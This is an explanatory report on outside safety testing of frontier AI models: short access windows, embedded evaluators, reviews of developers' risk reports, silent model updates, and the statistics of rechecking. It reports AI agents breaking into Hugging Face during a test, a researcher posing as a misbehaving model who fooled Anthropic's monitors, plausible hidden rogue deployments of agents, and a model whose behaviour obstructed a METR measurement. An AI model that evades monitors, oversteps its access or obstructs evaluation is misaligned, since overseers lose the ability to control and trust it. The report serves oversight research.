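Outside evaluators of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, depend on the developer for access to the model they are checking. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside testing of early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that the outside work on GPT-5 covered scheming, deception, hacking, planning laboratory experiments and acting independently for long periods. Each of these topics could occupy a research team for months.

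The time available is usually much shorter. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the access periods that developers and evaluators have published, mostly in system cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's tests). Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is less reliable than the documents it quotes.

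| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

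Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days (four working weeks) is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The UK institute had 15% of that time for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 came closest. METR first got access exactly four weeks before the release, but it spent three weeks on the evaluation and had shared preliminary results by then. GPT-4.5 came out before the Code existed, so its seven days did not breach it.

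An evaluator with too little time can decline to give a verdict, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers or work against them, received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, for a release on 5 February. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. This was more honest than a hurried verdict, but the release went ahead without a formal assessment from Apollo.

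Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The published testing periods are better evidence that the time is short than that it is shrinking. They are consistent with a decline if the comparison starts with GPT-5, but not if it starts with GPT-4.5, and many developers never disclose how long testers had.

The testers also complained that they often share one access point to the model, with a cap on usage, which makes the first problem worse. Suppose an evaluator wants a model to attempt 100 tasks three times each, and each attempt takes a day. Those 300 days of model time fit into a week if 43 attempts can run at once, but take a month if only ten can. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said at a conference panel covered by The Information that models were approaching the point where they could work for weeks or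 indefinitely, and that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it.

More time would not solve everything. *The perilous state of frontier AI* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour kept METR from completing its June 2026 measurement of how long the model could work unaided. A test just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a safety test, before anything had been released. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by sending prompts to a finished model.

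### Evaluators inside the company

METR had already tried studying whole companies instead of a single release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that repeating such an assessment periodically is much more promising for this kind of risk than testing one model at its public release.

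In the same period, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled existing monitoring systems with modest effort. No outside test could have found this weakness. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models at the time did their hard thinking in readable text, so METR judged that a model would have found the same attack very difficult.

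In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outsiders continuous access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with "employee-like" access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

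Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match the employee-level access. The agreements OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, cover four organisations and are more limited than he promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made the same comparison. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four, also wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

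Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in full. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models and OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. The most important limit is that Transluce can publish results only about released models, although it will also see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The public report would therefore omit a serious fault found only in the internal model, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

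Apollo Research has a larger arrangement, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), they will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

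The other two arrangements differ in who the findings are for. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities there. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is worth less to readers outside OpenAI as an independent check. All of these agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and request a delay before publication.

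In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how redaction can limit the evidence a report presents. It estimated how much AI was speeding up AI development at the company. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic let METR disclose this, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

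A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. A confidential copy would be a reasonable compromise, since a committee can examine evidence without handing it to a rival. Without one, the committee has to rely on METR's judgement, much as the public does.

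Some critics think METR's judgement is not independent enough to rely on. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close personal ties to the people it checks, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

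The financial side is better. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though it does accept free access and usage. Its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. METR has also published findings unfavorable to the companies that hosted it. But a critical report is only partial evidence of independence, because readers can't see which criticisms an evaluator softened or left out. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

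Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority that METR lacks. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will partly change this by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first such requirement in any US state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the auditors learn will still depend on what they can see and how well they understand it.

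### Checking the developer's argument

An evaluator with little access can still check a developer's reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company could probably contain harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. A reader can check whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the conclusion would still follow if one were false.

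METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. METR had agreed to the review before the employee-like access began, on older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

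They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed this mainly to its models' limited capabilities and less to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

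This is more useful than a simple yes or no. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the conclusion may no longer hold once a stronger one arrives, whereas it might last longer if the risk were low because of good monitoring. The review required no experiments on the models, but it meant taking most of the developer's facts on trust. If Anthropic had wrongly described how a model behaved in training, reading the report would probably not have revealed it.

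Evaluators can reduce this dependence by asking for more information. When METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on automated AI research, it had five passages that the public could not read, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It had much more for the August report's section on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

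That disagreement depended partly on a number that public readers did not have. Anthropic's public report described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, and a reader who checked its logic would have found nothing wrong, but only someone with access to the private version could see how close the estimate was to 2.

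### Where future checkers will come from

Every arrangement so far assumes that somebody has the experience to judge the work. Catalini and colleagues think that AI may slowly remove that experience in two ways. They call the first the "missing junior loop." People learn to judge legal memos by writing many of them and having someone correct them. If AI writes the routine memos, firms have less reason to hire juniors, and years later fewer people will have the experience to check its work.

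Their second mechanism, the "codifier's curse," affects people who are already experts. A firm pays its best reviewers to record their judgements, which become training data for systems that replace the reviewers. Each expert may be acting sensibly, since the firm pays for the recording and somebody else might do it anyway, but together they reduce demand for their own profession.

The first problem could go unnoticed at first. Suppose an organisation has ten senior reviewers, each of whom stays for ten years, so that one leaves every year. It hires two juniors a year, and one of each pair becomes a senior reviewer after five years. If it stops hiring juniors today, it will still have ten senior reviewers in five years, because the juniors already in training will replace those who leave. After that it will lose one a year, leaving five senior reviewers ten years from now. For the first five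 years, the organisation saves money and sees no loss of quality, so the lack of a shortage now is weak evidence against the argument.

The evidence in its favor is also indirect. If STOC's organisers are right that authors can now solve problems without understanding them, doing the work no longer teaches people as reliably as it did. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers commented on a smaller share of code changes than before, and junior developers can learn from such comments. Neither case shows that people became worse at checking, and the company's automated reviews may also have taught developers something.

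The codifier's curse is the less worrying of the two in one respect. It leaves the organisation with fewer human checkers, but if recorded judgements let a system check routine work well, the organisation also needs fewer. The danger is in work that the records don't cover. A system might learn from 10,000 verdicts on ordinary benefit claims while the few people who could handle an unusual one retire.

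Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as a response to their own warning. They expect AI-generated exercises to reveal people's aptitudes sooner and shorten the time it takes to master a skill. One plausible mechanism is that trainees see more errors and find out immediately which ones they missed. If one in ten real answers is wrong, a trainee who checks 200 in a week sees 20 errors, compared with 100 in 200 practice answers where half are wrong. Real work rarely provides immediate feedback, because a reviewer may never hear about an error they missed.

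Practice of this kind is easiest to arrange where somebody already knows the right answer. For investment advice, a trainer could use old memos, with the names removed, about companies whose fate is now known. But it would still take years to learn whether a trainee who does well on these memos is good at judging new companies. Trainees might also get used to finding an error in every second answer, then check less carefully in real work, where most answers are correct. The trainer would therefore need to lower the error rate towards the real one before the training ends.

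Choosing which errors to include in practice sets is even harder, because the sets have to be updated as models change. A trainee who has learned to spot invented legal cases may be unprepared for a newer model that cites real cases that don't support its argument.

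## Recording which model was checked and when the result expires

An error rate measured in March can be out of date by June if the system has changed. The organisation may have no way of knowing, because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name.

### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that always refers to that version. An alias is a name that the provider can switch to a different snapshot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases. An error rate measured in the first month would soon have described a snapshot that the alias no longer referred to.

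A model's name doesn't always make clear whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's older short names, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, are aliases for dated snapshots. Since the 4.6 generation, names without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, have been snapshots, and Anthropic says it is a common misconception that they are aliases. Abraham and Bucknall call claude-sonnet-4-6 an alias in one passage but describe the newer names correctly in another. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* advised customers to use specific versions in production, because aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

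A snapshot fixes a model's weights, the numbers set in training. The model's answers also depend on the software around it, which can change separately.

| What changes | Example | Does using a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| Numerical precision | A hosting company rounds the weights to save money | Not necessarily |
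| System prompt (standing instructions) | The organisation asks for shorter answers | No |
| Filters | A new safety filter blocks questions about medicines | No |
| Routing | Some requests go to a different model | No |
| Retrieval | The handbook that the system searches gets a new edition | No |
| Tools | The model loses access to a calculator | No |
| Reasoning | A new default gives the model less time to reason | Only if the organisation sets this itself |

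Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent when it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't publicly disclose it. Some changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 incident at Anthropic in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, although the interface customers used had not changed.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider changes how the same model runs, for example by adding a filter, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Google replaced a model in this way in October 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Either kind of drift can make the old error rate wrong. An organisation may be able to undo a changed setting, but it needs to evaluate a replacement model from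 scratch. It cannot tell from the outputs alone which kind of drift has happened.

### Early evidence of change

In an early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. Half of the test numbers were prime. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only composite numbers.

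The June version of GPT-4 was better at programming than the earlier version, but worse for any software that ran its output directly. The share of programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mostly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed these marks, 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, up from 52% for the earlier version.

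*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of GPT-5, run about two months apart under the same model name. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the tests, which could itself have caused a difference. However, GPT-4o's results were roughly equal in both, so a change in the GPT-5 service is more likely.

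### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini measured how well an audit holds up over a year. The audit imitated a tool that an investment fund might use. A language model read a start-up's pitch and its founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, gender and university varied. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious (the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). A model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per pitch.

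Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. On 18 and 19 October 2026, Facchini tested six models again, this time on six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

By the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used. OpenAI still served GPT-4.1 under its 2025 identifier, but has since announced that it will shut the model down in January 2027.

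On the original pitch, every model in every round gave more money to founders from elite universities. Facchini chose this preference because it was large enough to track, and doesn't claim that it is unfair, since an elite degree might have some economic value. Facchini measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 0.47 to 0.37 in a year, about four fifths of its original size, and was 0.38 five weeks later.

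The evidence for this decline is weaker than 5,400 calls a round might suggest, because the calls used only 36 founder names. The fall is statistically significant if every call counts as independent evidence, but not if each name counts once. Facchini found stronger evidence that something changed by testing all nine measured effects together (p = 0.005). One of these effects, a preference for founders with French names, went from 0.30 to zero. The 2025 and 2026 prompts were identical, so they can't have caused the change. But Facchini did not record in 2025 which model the provider reported using, and can't determine what caused the change.

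The DeepSeek results show how an old audit could mislead someone who applied it to a successor. The 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, however, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds.

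Facchini also compared how much warning each company promised before retiring a generally available model with what it gave.

| Company | Notice it states | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None retired |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is on record |
| Google | None | 3.5 months |

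The stated notice periods therefore range from zero to six months. Facchini could compare stated and actual notice for two companies, and both gave less than they had stated. The shortfall may not be typical of OpenAI, which gave six months' notice for GPT-5.1 and several other models on 1 October 2026, according to its deprecations page. Companies can also edit the documentation that contains these periods, and none of the contracts Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

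### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, rates nine model providers on 29 questions about how they disclose changes. Scores ranged from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere, with an average of 44%. All nine providers offer versioned identifiers, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin (request by a fixed identifier). Two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently refers to.

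No provider lets an outsider connect a response to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it. For example, customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI's report on GPT-5's safety gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without identifying which snapshot they belong to. Anthropic comes closest because it names the snapshot it evaluated, but customers still have to trust that the same weights, filters and instructions produce the responses they receive.

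The scores measure disclosure, not how often models change, so a provider that rarely changes its models could still score badly. One person did the scoring, although a co-author then audited the evidence. Some of the criteria are strict, but they are technically possible to meet. For example, the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents, so an evaluator who recorded it can later confirm that the contents are the same.

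### How to recheck a model

Since outsiders can't verify which model a provider is running, an organisation has to compare the system's behaviour with a record of how it behaved before. The record should include the date of each answer, the model identifier the organisation requested and the one the provider returned. It should also include the system prompt, the settings, and the versions of any documents or tools the system used. Outside evaluators who have only a few days before a release need the same record, because they may be testing an early checkpoint.

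In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies of AI models and found that only seven gave a precise model identifier. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so we can't tell from them how common the omission is.

The organisation also needs a regression set, a fixed collection of questions for testing each new version. Chishti and colleagues recommend sorting the questions by what could go wrong and setting a separate standard for each group, because an improvement in one group can hide a failure in another. The organisation with 10,000 answers might have separate groups for payment amounts, deadlines and appeals. It could accept slightly clumsier wording in a new version, but not more wrong deadlines. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose also testing each update on fresh questions to show how the system handles subjects that the public has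 only recently started asking about.

The team should run one version twice before comparing it with another. Language models usually give somewhat different answers each time, so some verdicts will change even if the model hasn't. In a small trial by Chishti and colleagues, a program written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the service, but random variation could also explain a single failure.

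Chen and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%. The March and June versions differed from each other on 27%, far more than random variation would explain.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a comparison between two runs of the same model a null test, because the true difference is zero. Across 40 such tests, each with 180 questions about whether a model would put its own interests first, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A team that skipped the null test could easily have mistaken a difference of that size for a real decline.

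The last step is to compare versions using the same questions, settings and standard of judgement. If a model grades the answers, the same version must grade both sets. Kaplan found that the reasoning setting matters in particular. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models could reason before answering, the two showed no detectable difference on the self-interest questions. With reasoning off, the first model gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than the copy. An organisation that might later turn reasoning off to save money should test with it on and off.

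### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose the old version gets 90% of answers right and the organisation wants to know if a new one has fallen to 87%. That would mean 300 more wrong answers a week. If the team puts different questions to the two versions, the number it needs for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.90 and p₂ is 0.87. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 questions per version.

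Putting the same questions to both versions takes far fewer. Some questions are easy for any version and some are hard, and a paired comparison removes most of this variation. The number now depends on c, the share of questions on which the verdict changes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × c / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 7% of verdicts change, 5% from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the team needs about 610 questions. If 15% change and the net drop in accuracy is still 3 points, it needs about 1,310. A model whose verdicts often change by chance therefore requires a larger set, which is another reason to run the null test.

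A model's accuracy can change much less than its answers do. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a US medical licensing exam, its score fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between versions, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8% of the answers could have become wrong while 4% became right. A hospital that had told its staff which questions the model could handle would have had to revise more of that advice than it would expect from the drop in score.

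At 12 minutes each, checking 610 new answers takes 122 hours, more checking time than the organisation has in a week. The old version's verdicts are already on file, and a program can reuse the verdict wherever a short answer such as a date has not changed. If the team has only one week, it can make 500 checks, enough to detect a fall of about 3.3 points. Detecting a fall half that size would take four times as many questions.

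Adding a new question helps more than rewording an existing one. Kaplan asked 30 questions in six wordings each, but counted the 180 answers as 30 independent pieces of evidence because answers to reworded questions tend to be right or wrong together. Kaplan also found that results for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Some of that difference may be random, but it is as large as the fall in this example, so it would be sensible to spread the test over several days before blaming a new version.

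If the test finds no difference, the team should work out how large a drop in accuracy could have gone undetected. With 610 paired questions, 7% of verdicts changing and a measured difference of zero, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to +1.8 points, so the new version could still produce up to 180 more wrong answers a week.

A smaller automatic test can help the organisation decide when these hours of checking are needed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents an inexpensive way for ordinary customers to detect changes in a model's weights from its responses. The organisation could run such a detector daily and start a full recheck when it flags a change. But the detector can't replace the recheck, because a model can change without becoming less accurate.

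### Rechecking by calendar or by event

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, as NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains. The rule is easy to understand and applies whether or not anyone notices that the tool has changed. But in a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

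Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), so about six may appear between yearly audits. If the organisation's answers fell from 90% to 87% correct the day after a yearly check, it would send about 15,600 more wrong answers before the next check.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that a fixed schedule also wastes effort repeating old work when little has changed. The participants could not agree on how often to update a risk assessment, but generally thought that important events should trigger an update. Their examples included the release of a much more capable model and the discovery that an assumption was wrong.

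Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with a different duty for the provider. A large change in ability or in what the model refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable change in behaviour under the same name would require new documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or the system prompt would require a public log entry. The thresholds are only illustrative. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that a provider could keep its results steady on a known set of test questions while the model changed elsewhere.

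Facchini recommends that organisations using the models repeat the audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the technical fingerprint that some providers return with a response. Some changes come with none of these. Between two tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 five weeks apart, the model's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the identifier in its responses stayed the same. With only one repeat, Facchini couldn't rule out ordinary variation between runs, but if the service did change, a rule based only on announcements would have missed it.

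It therefore makes sense to require a recheck after certain events and also after a maximum interval, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends on the basis of aviation certification. The rule should also specify who has to start the recheck. For example, the organisation could require its head of review to order one whenever the provider announces a change, a detector raises an alarm or the benefits handbook gets a new edition, and after three months even if none of these happens.

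Rechecking after each of six releases a year would take 732 hours, about 14% of the organisation's reviewer time. Using a snapshot can reduce this, because the organisation can test a new version only when it wants to switch. It will eventually have to switch, though, because the provider will retire the snapshot. Three months' notice gives it time to run the comparison and perhaps try a different model if the successor does badly, while two weeks is barely enough to check one candidate.

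### Which findings carry over to a new model

When the studies in Iacono's sample appeared, the newest model in each was typically 281 days old, and 35 of the 40 had tested a model family that already had a successor. This matters a great deal for some conclusions. On a standard test of fixing software, OpenAI's reported score rose from 33% with GPT-4o to 75% with GPT-5, although the test was also run differently. Other conclusions may last longer. Iacono proposes judging each claim separately instead of treating a whole study as current or out of date. The first four rows of the table draw on that proposal.

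| Old finding | Is it likely to hold for a successor? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rankings, what AI cannot do | No | A new test of the successor |
| Refusals, speed and cost | No, and they can change without a new model | A test of the whole service |
| A typical kind of error | Sometimes | A retest of representative failures |
| How people use or trust AI | Often | A reason to think the effect doesn't depend on the model's ability |
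| A bias found in many models | Its direction more than its size | The same bias in several successors, on more than one measure |
| Test questions, correct answers and scoring rules | Usually | Confirmation that the task and the facts are the same |

Iacono has not tested how well these categories predict which findings last. The last row follows *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), which argues that an evaluator does not have to start from scratch with a new model. Working out the correct answer to each question may take most of the effort in building the organisation's regression set. The organisation can keep those answers until the benefit rules change, and needs new verdicts only on what the new model writes.

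A study's findings can expire at different times. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes Oxford research which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5.2 by the time the article appeared in February 2026. The error rate probably doesn't apply to the newer model, but people may still leave out important symptoms. Researchers could test a newer model on the original participants' questions, but the test would be imperfect because a better model might ask about the missing symptoms, and the participants would not be there to answer.

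Facchini's study is fairly good evidence that the next model will also prefer elite universities. The preference appeared in models from five companies and in their successors, and in October 2026 it was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A fund could reasonably assume that a new model has the preference until a test shows otherwise. But if its old model didn't have a particular bias, the fund shouldn't assume that the new one doesn't either, because the new one was trained differently.

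### Systems that learn after release

All of these methods need a fixed version to test, and a system that keeps updating its weights as people use it doesn't have one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason for their request, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns that users are happier when it gives in, it may gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. In January 2026, the Initiative judged that large-scale learning of this kind had not yet reached the leading models.

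Many systems already change while their weights stay the same, by remembering earlier conversations or looking up documents. The operator can delete a bad document or memory, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove something harmful from the weights. Memory still complicates checking, because two users with different histories may get different answers from the same snapshot. A team can test such a system with an empty memory and again with a few typical ones, and record which memories the tests used.

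For systems whose weights change, the Initiative suggests limiting how far behaviour may move from the tested version, with automatic re-evaluation beyond that limit. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the system has learned. Both ideas are at an early stage. A system that learns from every conversation may also learn from the test itself and behave more carefully whenever it recognises one. Testers could avoid this by testing a saved copy with learning switched off.

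They would also have to compare each copy with the version they first approved, not just with the previous one. Suppose a system that answers 90% of questions correctly is updated every week, and each update lowers that share by 0.2 percentage points. A set of 610 questions would be very unlikely to detect a drop that small, so every update would probably pass. After 15 weeks, the share would have fallen to 87%.

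## Deciding which outputs to check, and how many

An organisation that can check 500 of its 10,000 weekly AI answers may want to estimate the error rate, or to catch as many harmful errors as it can before the answers go out. A random sample suits estimating the error rate. To catch harmful errors, reviewers should check the answers where errors are most likely or would do the most damage, but those answers won't be typical of the full 10,000.

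Suppose 1,000 of the answers are high-stakes, such as those about payments, and that 24% of these and 11% of the other 9,000 are wrong. That makes 240 + 990 = 1,230 errors, or 12.3%, a little more than the one in ten assumed so far. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that reviewers notice every error in the answers they check, although real reviewers miss some.

### What 500 random checks can show

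An audit sample is a set of outputs that a team picks for checking by a known random procedure. If a share p of the n sampled answers is wrong, the 95% margin of error is

margin = ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 checks and 12.3% errors, the margin of error is ±2.9 points, so the true rate is probably between 9.4% and 15.2%. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of checks, so narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 4,100 checks, or eight weeks of reviewing. The total number of answers hardly matters, and 500 checks would give almost the same margin if the organisation sent 100,000 answers a week.

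The formula fails when errors are very rare. If reviewers find none in 500 checks, it gives a margin of zero, even though the system may still make errors. A better method is to calculate how high the error rate could plausibly be when reviewers find no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for side effects in small medical trials. This is very close to 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the "rule of three".

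If checks on a random 500 of a week's 10,000 answers find no serious error, the rate could still be 0.6%, or 60 serious errors a week. If only one of the 10,000 answers is disastrous, the sample has a 5% chance of including it.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the same limits apply to safety tests. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing the whole test. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the model fails once in 10,000. At 500 checks a week, checking 30,000 answers would take 60 weeks, by which time the provider may well have replaced the model.

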